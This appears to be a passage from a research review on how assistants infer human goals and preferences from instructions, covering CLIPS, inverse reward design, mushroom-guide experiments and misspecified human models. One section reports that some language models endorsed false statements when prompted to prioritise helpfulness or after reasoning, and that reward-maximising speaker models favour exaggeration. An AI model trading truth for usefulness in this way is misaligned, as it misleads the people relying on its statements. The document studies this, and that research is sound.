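Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested assistants that kept updating their inferences after the instruction. In the grid puzzle, this raised the precision of the actions-only method from 0.43 to 0.88, but its plans were still 15% longer than those of CLIPS in the main test. In the household problems, its plans were only 3% longer. With continued updating, CLIPS's own household plans were 12% longer on average than in the main test, because in one problem the assistant and the simulated speaker got stuck reacting to each other.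 The household results therefore give little reason to think that understanding the instruction saves much time if the assistant can keep watching the speaker.

Further observation also corrected CLIPS's error in the one grid problem where it had inferred the wrong goal. The speaker's early actions there were a poor way to reach the gem they wanted, so CLIPS confidently inferred a different gem and gave the wrong help. With more actions to observe, its precision and recall rose to 1.00 across all 30 grid problems. Further observation helps if the speaker's later actions point to the real goal. But the speaker who has mixed up the two locks would walk towards the blue one, which would make the assistant more confident in its mistake.

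Ying and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in their model, which could make wrong inferences if the speaker stood idle for a few extra steps. CLIPS allows for more kinds of speaker, but the grid failure shows that they do not cover every departure from a good plan.

### Language models on the same puzzle

The GPT-4V scores are now of historical interest. GPT-4V made many of its errors because it misread the picture. It referred to labels that weren't there and didn't identify which gems were behind which doors, although its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise fairly consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the maze.

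Saad and colleagues later gave language models 20 problems on 16 grids adapted from the same set, written out as text. GPT-4o identified the goal in 85% of them, compared with 80% for 52 students. But GPT-4o had seven worked examples and some extra rules, while the students had only two examples. When it received essentially the same information as the students, it scored 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 60% under those conditions and 80% with the extra help.

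The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear. The reported scores imply that GPT-4o, given the students' information, called all 20 instructions unclear, though 8 were clear. With the extra help, it still called 5 of those 8 unclear. An assistant that asked a question whenever it judged an instruction unclear would ask far too often.

### Fitting the model to the problems

Some of CLIPS's success comes from choices its designers made separately for each setting. They chose the costs and the planning method by hand, as well as the list of salient actions. For the household problems, they left out every command in which the speaker would also act, because none of the test instructions were of that kind. They also assumed a noisier speaker, to match the less efficient actions in those problems. These choices are reasonable for a demonstration, but they mean the scores don't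 show how well CLIPS would do in a setting its designers had not studied.

No one can repeat the grid experiment exactly, because it used *curie*, a model OpenAI withdrew in January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect *davinci-002*, which they used for the household problems, to give similar results.

The small sets of goals are a more basic limit. CLIPS evaluates every goal and, for each one, every command the speaker might have in mind. If a command can include up to three actions, a plan with 10 salient actions gives 175 combinations before CLIPS discards the unlikely ones, and a plan with 50 gives 20,875.

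*Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a way around the first part of this problem. The program proposes goals that fit what the person has achieved so far and keeps those that best explain the person's actions, so it doesn't have to check every goal. It is as accurate as an exact calculation over as many as 800 goals, and can take as little as 0.08 seconds per action. But it infers goals from actions alone, and extending CLIPS to richer goals and instructions was still a plan in 2024. *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025) proposes a version that could also tell users things they may not know, which a speaker with a false belief would need.

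Another paper, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), describes a cooking robot that infers a person's goal from words and actions without a fixed list of goals. The robot hears a preference such as "I want something sweet and healthy" and watches what the person does. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well they fit, so the robot doesn't need a model of planning for each one. The robot asks a question if it is unsure enough to justify interrupting.

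Across 967 simulated sessions, the robot's best guess was right 57.5% of the time when it could not ask questions, hardly better than the 56.7% for a method that used only dialogue, but it took far fewer wrong steps (4.9 per session compared with 13.4). When it could ask questions and used a larger language model, its accuracy rose to 78.9% and its wrong steps fell to 3.1. It asked about two questions per session. The trials with real people were only a demonstration, with three participants and a delay of 12 to 14 seconds at each step.

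### No mistaken speakers

The simulated cooks in Ghose and colleagues' study make no mistakes, and their stated preferences always fit the dish they are making. The CLIPS problems are similar, in that no speaker in either the grid or the household set has a false belief. The grid problems differ in whether the instruction is ambiguous or partial, whether it mentions the speaker's own actions, and how much doubt remains about the goal. The household problems differ in whether the number or the type of item is unclear, and in how many instructions the speaker gives.

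If the speaker asked for the wrong key, "Bring me the blue key" would still look like one of the easy cases, because the request is clear and seems to leave little doubt about the goal. Testing mistaken requests like this would also require different scoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define the right help as the best action consistent with the instruction, so an assistant would lose marks for bringing the red key, even if the speaker needed it to reach the gold. We also can't tell from the human judgments what the assistant should do, because the raters only judged speakers who could see the whole map.

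## What does an assistant learn if it treats language as reward design?

An assistant using CLIPS infers what the speaker wants on one occasion, and has no further use for that inference once the speaker has the coin. But people often speak with later occasions in mind. Someone who tells a new assistant "I can't stand early flights" expects it to remember this the next time it books a trip. To learn from such remarks, an assistant has to infer what the speaker values across many situations. One way to do this is to treat speech as a kind of reward design.

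### Reward design and its inverse

A reward function scores the things an artificial agent might do, and the agent tries to maximize its total score. Reward design means choosing this function so that the agent behaves well. The designer has a true reward in mind but may be unable to write all of it down, so they give the agent a simpler stand-in called a proxy. A proxy is good if an agent that pursues it also scores well on the true reward.

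Proxy rewards tend to fail in situations the designer didn't think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. When the robot encounters lava, it drives into it.

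Their remedy is to treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward r from the proxy r′ and the environment M that the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in M:

P(r′ | r, M) ∝ exp(β × V(r′; r, M))

V is the average true reward that an agent pursuing r′ would earn in M. The designer's choice again follows the Boltzmann model, with β now measuring how good the designer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the true reward.

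On Alice's lawn, a reward function that penalises lava produces the same driving as one that ignores it. Her proxy therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and the robot remains as unsure about it as it was before. It can be much more confident about grass, because a designer who liked grass would have written something else. If the robot also plans cautiously, it will go round the lava. (It would go round a harmless new surface too, for the same reason.)

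An exact calculation takes a lot of computing, because the robot has to compare Alice's proxy with all the others she might have written and work out a plan for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a shortcut in which the robot works out how it would behave on the lawn under her proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. The more the robot trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is.

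The method allows for only one kind of mistake, in which the speaker overlooks something. Alice forgot about lava, but she was right about the lawn, and the robot knows she had the lawn in mind.

### A guide to mushrooms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the reward designer to the speaker in the Rational Speech Act framework. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues take the comparison literally and treat an utterance as a proxy reward expressed in words. Most people can't write a reward function, but they can talk, even about things that aren't there, such as a poisonous mushroom the listener hasn't come across yet.

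In their model, the speaker is a guide and the listener is a tourist picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. There are nine kinds of mushroom, from spotted green (3) down to striped blue (−3). In symbols, the reward for taking mushroom a is:

R(a; w) = Σ w_f × φ_f(a)

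The sum runs over features f. φ_f(a) is 1 if the mushroom has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and w_f is the feature's value. The guide knows all the values, w, and the tourist knows none of them, so w corresponds to θ in an assistance game. Each patch contains three different kinds of mushroom, which makes 84 possible patches, and the tourist takes one mushroom from each patch visited. Because every task is a single choice, the model leaves out planning, which is most of the work in CLIPS.

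The guide can say one thing, either an instruction or a description. An instruction names a mushroom to take. A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because it settles what to do in only some situations. A description gives the value of one feature, as in "Blue is −2". A literal listener believes it, still treats the other features as equally likely to be good or bad, and makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 3.

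A helpful guide wants the tourist to end up with good mushrooms. The present utility of an utterance u is the reward it should bring in the patch s that they are both looking at:

U_present(u; s) = Σ π(a | u, s) × R(a; w)

The sum runs over the mushrooms in the patch, and π(a | u, s) is the probability that the tourist takes mushroom a after hearing u. The future utility is the average of the same quantity over all the patches the tourist might visit later:

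U_future(u) = Σ P(s′) × U_present(u; s′)

The guide combines the two according to the horizon H, the number of patches in which the tourist will use the advice:

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u; s) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

If H is 1, only the present patch counts. If H is 10, the present patch gets a tenth of the weight.

Suppose the patch in front of them contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). The table applies the formulas to four things the guide might say. The first two columns of figures give the present and future utilities, and the last three give the combined utility for different horizons.

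| Utterance | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch but does little good elsewhere. Only a third of all patches contain a spotted red mushroom. In the rest, the tourist picks at random from the other eight kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average, so the instruction's future utility is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8) = 0.25. "Green is +2" doesn't help here because this patch has no green mushrooms, but 64 of the 84 patches have at least one. If the tourist will visit one patch, the guide should give the instruction. For two patches, the warning about blue is the best of the four utterances, and for four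 patches it is better to mention green.

Sumers and colleagues found the same progression in their own example, from the spotted red mushroom to blue and then to green. When they simulated a nearly optimal guide who could only give instructions, the tourist earned 1.75 per patch at a horizon of H = 1, the maximum possible. Descriptions did almost as well at that horizon, because with three mushrooms there is often a description that singles out the best one. This becomes harder with more mushrooms in each patch, so the advantage of instructions grows. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar guide, which used only descriptions when H was above 2.

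### From the words back to the values

A pragmatic listener inverts this model to infer the values from what the guide said. A literal listener learns nothing from the instruction in the table that it can use in a patch without spotted red mushrooms. A pragmatic listener notices that the guide passed over a solid red mushroom, which differs only in texture. It infers that spots are probably worth more than a solid cap, and it can use that inference in any patch.

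How much the listener should infer depends on H. Alice's robot knew which environment she had in mind, but a speaker rarely announces how far ahead they are thinking. Sumers and colleagues therefore have the listener infer the horizon and the values together:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The sum runs over possible horizons, which in the simulations were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, all equally likely at first. Guides with a short horizon tend to give instructions and those with a long one tend to give descriptions, so the form of the utterance is evidence about the guide's horizon. The listener therefore draws cautious conclusions from "Take the spotted red one" and broader ones from "Spotted is +1". It can also learn about features the guide didn't mention. After "Green is +2", for example, it assigns a low probability to any texture being worth as much as 2 or as little as −2.

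### What people told the tourists

To see whether people talk like this, the researchers recruited 119 adults online to play the guide and excluded those who failed comprehension or attention checks. The remaining 99 each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances. The guide could see one patch and was told that the tourist would visit zero, one or three more, so H was 1, 2 or 4. Guides chose their utterances from menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and got no feedback on what the tourists did.

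Participants mostly gave instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was larger, as the model predicts. The researchers then gave the utterances to several simulated listeners. In the table below, future reward is a listener's average reward across all 84 patches. A listener picking at random would average 0, and one with perfect knowledge would average 1.75. The last column shows regret for listeners who also taste what they pick and learn from it. Regret is the total reward they lose over 25 picks compared with always taking the best mushroom available.

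| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the literal one. It even did slightly better than the listener that knew the true horizon, which shouldn't happen if people follow the model exactly. Some people were evidently thinking further or less far ahead than the tourist's itinerary called for. But that advantage is only 0.01, and it reverses when the listeners can also learn by tasting.

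The researchers set the guide's β to 3 because that value worked best on this same data, which slightly inflates the pragmatic listeners' scores. The effect is probably small, since the listener that inferred the horizon earned at least 0.85 with every whole-number β from 1 to 10.

Pragmatic reasoning raised the average reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. The whole advantage therefore comes from treating instructions as evidence. A listener that did this but took descriptions at face value would have earned an average reward of about 0.97.

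The regret figures show another drawback of taking instructions literally. The literal listener in that test had to take the named mushroom whenever it was available. This helped at first, because the instruction directed it to a decent mushroom. But 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best overall. A listener told to take solid green mushrooms had to keep taking them even after it worked out that spotted green ones were probably better.

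### Assuming the wrong horizon

A listener that assumes a horizon can assume one that is too short or too long. If it assumes H = 1, it takes every remark to be about the present patch and learns too little from people who were trying to teach it something general. In the experiment, this listener earned 0.83, hardly more than the literal listener. About two thirds of the utterances came from guides whose tourists had more patches to visit, so it failed to use much of the general advice.

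Assuming too long a horizon is riskier. Suppose a guide who is thinking only of the present patch says, "Take the spotted red one." A listener that assumes the advice also applies to later patches may conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, and therefore that red is a good colour. In a later patch, it would then take a solid red mushroom (worth 0) over a solid green one (worth 2). The literal listener would have picked at random there, with a fair chance of getting the green one. When Sumers and colleagues simulated guides with a horizon of 1 and listeners that assumed longer horizons in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, the listeners overgeneralised and did worse than the literal listener.

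The listener that assumed H = 4 did better with the human data than in the simulations, earning 0.91, partly because most of the guides did have a longer horizon. An assistant that deals mainly with hurried people giving one-off orders might do worse with that assumption. Inferring the horizon is a sensible hedge, since it did best with real guides and avoided the overgeneralisation in the simulations, though it leads to more cautious conclusions than a listener with the right horizon could draw.

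### Exaggeration

The descriptions in the first table are all true, but the model doesn't require them to be. The guide's utility depends only on what the tourist picks. In the example patch, "Spotted is +1" has a present utility of 0.82, while "Spotted is +2", which is false, has 0.99. The false description scores higher because the tourist doesn't always take the mushroom that seems best, and a bigger number makes the right choice more likely. A guide who says "Spotted is +2" knows what spots are worth and misstates it on purpose, unlike the speaker who has mixed up the two locks.

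Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues noticed this a year earlier in simulations of guides who could only give descriptions (*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, 2021). A guide who cared only about giving the tourist true beliefs picked true statements at random, and the tourist earned 0.54 per patch. A guide who maximised the tourist's reward in the present patch told the truth only 36% of the time. The tourist earned 1.28 in that patch but, with the same beliefs, only 0.52 on average across all patches. Some false statements were exaggerations and others were inventions. For example, if a patch has a blue mushroom and two red ones, saying that red is worth 1 steers the tourist away from the blue.

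Guides became more truthful when they had to choose one statement for all nine kinds of mushroom. They told the truth 53% of the time, and the average reward across patches rose to 0.95. A guide who always picked the best available statement told the truth 100% of the time, because the best statement, "Green is +2", is true.

That last figure depends partly on the game's rules. The scale stops at 2, so a guide can't overstate the value of green. If "Green is +3" were allowed, it would score 1.285, compared with 1.277 for the truth, and a guide who cared only about reward would say it. A long horizon removes most of the incentive to mislead, but in this model it doesn't make honesty valuable in itself.

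People turned out to be more honest than the model. When the 99 participants gave descriptions, they almost always chose true ones, even where an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. (The menus limited the temptation, since they left out red and solid, and green and blue were already at the ends of the scale. That left mainly spots and stripes to exaggerate.)

This probably explains why pragmatic reasoning hurt performance on descriptions. The pragmatic listener model assumes that guides will exaggerate whenever doing so increases the listener's reward, so after "Spotted is +1" it still treats 2 as quite plausible. When speakers nearly always give the true value, the model discards good information. Sumers and colleagues conclude that a better model would assume that speakers care about truth as well as the listener's reward.

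### Truth and usefulness together

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, built such a model. The speaker cares about what the listener believes and also about what the listener does as a result. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the combined utility as:

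U(u) = λ × U_helpful(u) + (1 − λ) × U_honest(u)

U_helpful is the present utility defined earlier. U_honest is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight λ ranges from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about the listener's reward.

The 2023 paper describes two experiments. In the first, participants balanced truth and usefulness when choosing what to say, and their choices differed from those of a speaker who cared about only one. In the second, truth and usefulness conflicted, and participants used a slider to indicate whether they would make a single given statement or stay silent. They traded one off against the other, becoming more willing to say something false as it became more helpful. Linglib, a library of linguistic theories written as computer code, lists the fitted values of λ as 0.55 for the first experiment and 0.75 for the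 second. λ fell to 0.35 and 0.15 when the researchers nudged participants towards truth, and rose to 0.85 and 0.90 when they nudged them towards usefulness.

These weights are consistent with how honest the earlier participants were. In the example patch, exaggerating the value of spots gains the tourist 0.17 but loses the guide 2 points of honesty, so the guide should do it only if λ is above 0.92. If a true statement is nearly as good for the tourist, the guide will usually choose it. Falsehoods become attractive when the only alternative is to say nothing, which may be why λ was higher in the second experiment.

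An assistant should therefore trust a knowledgeable speaker's description more than it would under pure reward design, but not completely, because people round numbers and simplify when they think it will help. The right amount of trust also depends on the occasion, since a few words of instruction were enough to change λ a lot.

Liu and colleagues had language models play the guide. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo was stricter than people and refused to endorse false statements however useful they were, but it endorsed some when told to care only about being helpful. Asking models to reason before answering also tended to shift them towards usefulness. In the first test, four of the seven models showed very strong evidence of this shift, and most of the models told more falsehoods after reasoning.

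### Booking flights

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to sentences that people typed freely, which are closer to ordinary speech than menus of mushrooms. In one example, a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be expensive. An assistant that looks only at the chosen flight might conclude that the customer likes both JetBlue and paying more. But the customer said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight", which suggests that they chose it for the airline. They may well prefer cheap flights when other things are equal.

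In their model, the speaker has two aims, which are to get the right flight now and to reveal preferences that will be useful later. If θ stands for the customer's preferences and s for the flights on offer, the utterance model is:

P(u | θ, s) = α × P_action(u | θ, s) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

P_action describes a customer who finds the best flight on offer and chooses words that would lead a listener to it. P_reward describes a customer who states their preferences without regard to the flights on offer. The weight α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, plays a similar role to 1/H in the mushroom model, but the two models combine the aims differently. Sumers and colleagues' guide adds up each utterance's scores on both aims, so a good utterance has to do reasonably well on both. In Lin and colleagues' model, an utterance can be probable because it serves either aim. P_reward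 also comes from a model trained on what people wrote, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that they will exaggerate whenever doing so helps.

The researchers collected the sentences from a two-player game between a customer and an assistant. The customer received a made-up set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights. After the first round, the assistant could guess which flight the customer wanted or ask for another hint. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking for a hint lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some players wrote only enough to identify a flight ("the cheaper the better"), while others described their likes and dislikes at length.

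Lin and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 random sets of three flights per round, counting how often its estimate of the preferences picked the flight the customer would have wanted. Random guessing would score 33%. A version that learned only from the chosen flights (α = 1) scored 52.8%, and one that learned only from the stated preferences (α = 0) scored 57.8%. The full model (α = 0.5) scored 59.1%. A model given the exact value of three of the eight features and no information about the rest scored 60.2%.

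The full model's gain over using stated preferences alone is small on average, but it tends to grow over a game. The words are most informative early, because people begin with their strongest preferences. After that they often repeat themselves, while each new choice of flight still reveals something about the features they haven't mentioned. Misreadings also worsen the full model's performance, since the component that works out which flight the customer means was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds it got wrong, the full model's lead over the version that used only stated preferences was 6 percentage points after six utterances.

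Fixing α at 0.5 for every sentence also limits accuracy. When the researchers switched between the two simpler versions, using whichever was more accurate in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. A real assistant couldn't do this, because it would need to know the customer's true preferences to tell which version was more accurate. But the result suggests that an assistant could benefit from judging, sentence by sentence, how far ahead the speaker is looking, as the listener in the mushroom game does. That is harder with free text, where the form of a sentence is a weaker clue. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may have a lasting preference for JetBlue or may just be identifying a flight.

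All these scores come from the 91 games in which the players did best, so they measure how well the method works with people who explain themselves clearly.

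## What do these methods conclude when the speaker is wrong about the world?

CLIPS and the reward-design models assume that the speaker has the facts right. In the mushroom experiment, Sumers and colleagues ensured this by letting participants open a pop-up showing all the values at any time and ending the experiment early for anyone who failed a quiz on them. We therefore have to use the methods' equations to work out what they conclude when the speaker is mistaken. The next three cases do this with invented probabilities and are not reported experiments.

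### The wrong key

When the speaker who wants the gold coin says "Bring me the blue key", the assistant becomes 95% sure that the goal is silver. The speaker's next move depends on their mistake. If they think the gold is in the other room, they will walk to the blue lock. If they know which room holds the gold but misremember the colour of its lock, they will ask for the blue key and walk to the gold room.

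Take the second speaker, and suppose a step towards the gold room has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is gold and 0.2 if it is silver. With equal priors, the weights are:

silver: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.095

gold: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.020

P(silver | words and step) = 0.095 / 0.115 = 0.83

The step favours gold by 4 to 1, but the words favour silver by 19 to 1, so the assistant still thinks silver is more likely. As before, it takes 10 steps if the assistant fetches the right key first and 20 if not, so the expected number of steps is 11.7 for the blue key and 18.3 for the red key. The assistant brings the blue key.

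If the speaker keeps walking, the probability of silver falls to 54% after a second step and 23% after a third. The assistant would then correctly switch to the red key. But it can explain the request only as a slip or a planning mistake, which matters if the speaker repeats the request. CLIPS treats each request as a new sample from the speaker's plan, so a second "Bring me the blue key" multiplies the odds of silver by another 19. If the speaker repeats the request after the first step, the probability of silver rises from 83% to 98.9%. CLIPS also ignores any hypothesis with a weight below 2% when it chooses an action, so it would no longer consider gold.

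The speaker who wrongly thinks the gold is in the other room is harder to help. After one step towards the blue lock, the model's probability that the speaker wants silver rises to 98.7%. The model treats the speaker's words and the step as separate evidence, even though both come from the same false belief.

An assistant that drew one goal at random from the posterior would do slightly better here, because with 83% of the probability on silver, it would bring the red key about one time in six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found that the random version sometimes gave the right help in the one grid problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. Over all 30 problems, though, its precision was 0.91, compared with 0.97 for CLIPS.

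### A key that isn't there

Now suppose the speaker says "Bring me the green key" and there is no green key. No plan includes one, so no command in the model mentions one. But the language model that scores the words gives almost any sentence some probability. Say the request gets 0.0010 if the goal is silver and 0.0004 if it is gold. Then, with equal priors:

P(silver | "green") = 0.0010 / (0.0010 + 0.0004) = 0.71

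The assistant ends up with 71% for silver and 29% for gold. This gap may only reflect that the language model gives "green" a slightly higher score as a substitute for "blue" than for "red", but it looks like ordinary, moderately strong evidence for silver.

The weights add up to the overall probability of the request, which is 0.0007 for the green request and 0.5 for the blue one, about 700 times as high. CLIPS divides the weights by this total at every step and then doesn't use it again. An assistant could keep the total and treat a low value as a sign that the model doesn't fit, but it would need a fair comparison, because any long or unusual sentence has a low probability. For example, it could score the same words against an imaginary command for a green key. If they are hundreds of times more probable under that command than under any real one, the speaker is probably asking for something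 the model leaves out.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default behaviour when a person does something that its model rules out. This works if the model gives impossible events a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives them small positive probabilities, so the assistant would need a threshold below which it treats an event as impossible. The literal followers in the CLIPS tests would also bring some key, because they consider only commands that are possible in the current state and rescale the probabilities.

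The literal listener in the mushroom game picks at random when the named mushroom isn't in the patch. This doesn't help the guide, but at least the listener doesn't infer from the failed request what the guide wants.

In the earlier example, the pragmatic listener tends to treat "Take the spotted green one" as advice for later patches. The patch contained a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a solid blue one. The instruction has a utility of −0.33 for a guide thinking only of that patch. For a guide with a horizon of 4, its utility is 0.48, slightly more than the 0.44 for "Take the spotted red one". If the guide has simply misread the patch, the listener infers the wrong horizon.

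### A false description

A description can be false because the speaker has the wrong facts. To see what happens then, we can split the value of a feature into two parts, what the speaker expects to happen and how much they would like it:

value of feature = Σ P(outcome | feature) × value of outcome

Suppose a good meal is worth 2 to the speaker and falling ill is worth −6. The speaker believes that half of all blue mushrooms make people ill, but in fact only one in twenty does:

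as the speaker believes: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2

as things are: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−6) = 1.6

The speaker honestly says "Blue is −2". With the right facts, the same person would be glad of a blue mushroom.

The mushroom model has one number for each feature, so it can't represent this difference. If the assistant later reads that blue mushrooms are mostly harmless, it has nothing to correct, because it stored the remark as a preference. A strictly literal listener would also learn nothing from tasting one, since "Blue is −2" rules out every other value. Sumers and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined advice with tasting, because false descriptions from a few participants, such as "Spotted is −1", made the calculation fail. They fixed it by giving the excluded values a tiny probability instead of zero.

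The pragmatic listener does allow for deliberate exaggeration by a guide who knows the true values, but an honest error doesn't fit that pattern.

Splitting the value in two isn't enough if the assistant still assumes that the speaker has the facts right. Suppose it knows the true risk of illness and that a good meal is worth 2, and wants to infer v, the value the speaker puts on falling ill:

−2 = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × v, so v = −78

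The speaker's actual figure is −6. The assistant has mistaken the speaker's false belief about blue mushrooms for an extreme fear of illness, and it will apply that estimate to everything else. A brown mushroom with a 3% risk of illness is worth 1.76 to this speaker, but the assistant would value it at −0.40 and leave it behind. To avoid this, the assistant has to infer what the speaker believes as well as what they want, as the methods in the next chapter do.

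### Why more noise doesn't help

One precaution is to lower β, which assumes a less reliable speaker. In the coin example, suppose the speaker uses the Boltzmann rule to choose between asking for the blue key and asking for the red one, and that β = 1 gives the 95% used above. The table shows the probability of silver after one request for the blue key and after four, ignoring any movement.

| β | One request | Four requests |
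|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

No positive β makes gold the likelier goal. A negative β would, but it describes a speaker who tries to ask for the wrong key. A low β makes the inference more cautious, but this effect shrinks as the speaker repeats the request, since four requests at β = 0.25 count exactly as much as one at β = 1.

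A low β suits random slips. A speaker who wants gold will usually say "red", so later requests will correct a mistaken first one. A speaker with a false belief will repeat the mistake, and each new request will increase the probability the assistant assigns to the wrong goal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general version of this contrast. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an assumed model of a person to infer a reward function from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. If only β is wrong, the inferred reward still puts every possible way of behaving in the right order, however large the error, because a wrong β only changes the scale of the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*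 (2024) extends this to people whose β varies with the reward they are pursuing.

The result is very different if the assistant is wrong about how the person thinks actions change the world. However small the mistake, the method can't guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the inferred and true rewards are nearly unrelated. The mixed-up locks can lead to this mistake, because the speaker expects the blue key to open a door it won't open.

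The result about β assumes that the assistant knows how the person would behave in every situation. An assistant that has heard only a few words from the person also needs β to decide how much weight to give those words, so a badly wrong β can still do harm in practice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can ruin the inference, but their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely to occur by chance. They show that the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under a further condition, which is roughly that once a rising reward has made an option less attractive, raising that reward further doesn't make the option more attractive again.

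They tested this on simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and on a game in which players land a spacecraft. The ten people who played the game tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In these tests, a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward, and small errors in the model did not make the reward much less accurate.

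Hong and colleagues' guarantee for false beliefs weakens as the largest gap between the outcomes a person expects and the real ones grows. If someone is wrongly certain that the blue key will open the gold room, that gap is as large as it can be, so the guarantee is at its weakest.

An assistant can still infer a person's goal from behavior that contains systematic errors if it knows about those errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows what kind of bias a simulated person has with one that always assumes Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for the only reward within view, without considering another one further away. The robot that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the nearer reward can't be much worse than the other.

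### The case for a simpler listener

If every model of the speaker is somewhat wrong, one that draws weaker conclusions may be safer. Milli and Dragan (2019) argue this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their "literal" robot assumes that people simply pursue their own goals, while their "pedagogic" robot assumes that people are trying to teach it. Both infer goals from behaviour, so the literal robot differs from a literal listener.

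In one example, a robot must infer from a person's route whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person going about their business is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a person teaching the robot would always take the grass. The literal robot assumes the person is going about their business, and the pedagogic robot assumes they are teaching. If the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden beforehand and the person takes the pavement, the literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed, while the pedagogic robot rules it out. If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot is wrong to be certain, because the person would have taken the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed.

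Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Write U for the payoff that the person and the robot share. Then:

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, pedagogic robot)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds in the best possible way to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher would. Therefore, wrongly assuming someone is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming they aren't.

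The next test of the robots used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved through grids where reaching the goal earned them 10 points and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, so the robot had eight possible sets of rules to choose from. Half of the study's design concerned teaching, so some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them.

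As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with non-teachers than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It had done better in simulations with ideal teachers, so the problem was its model of people.

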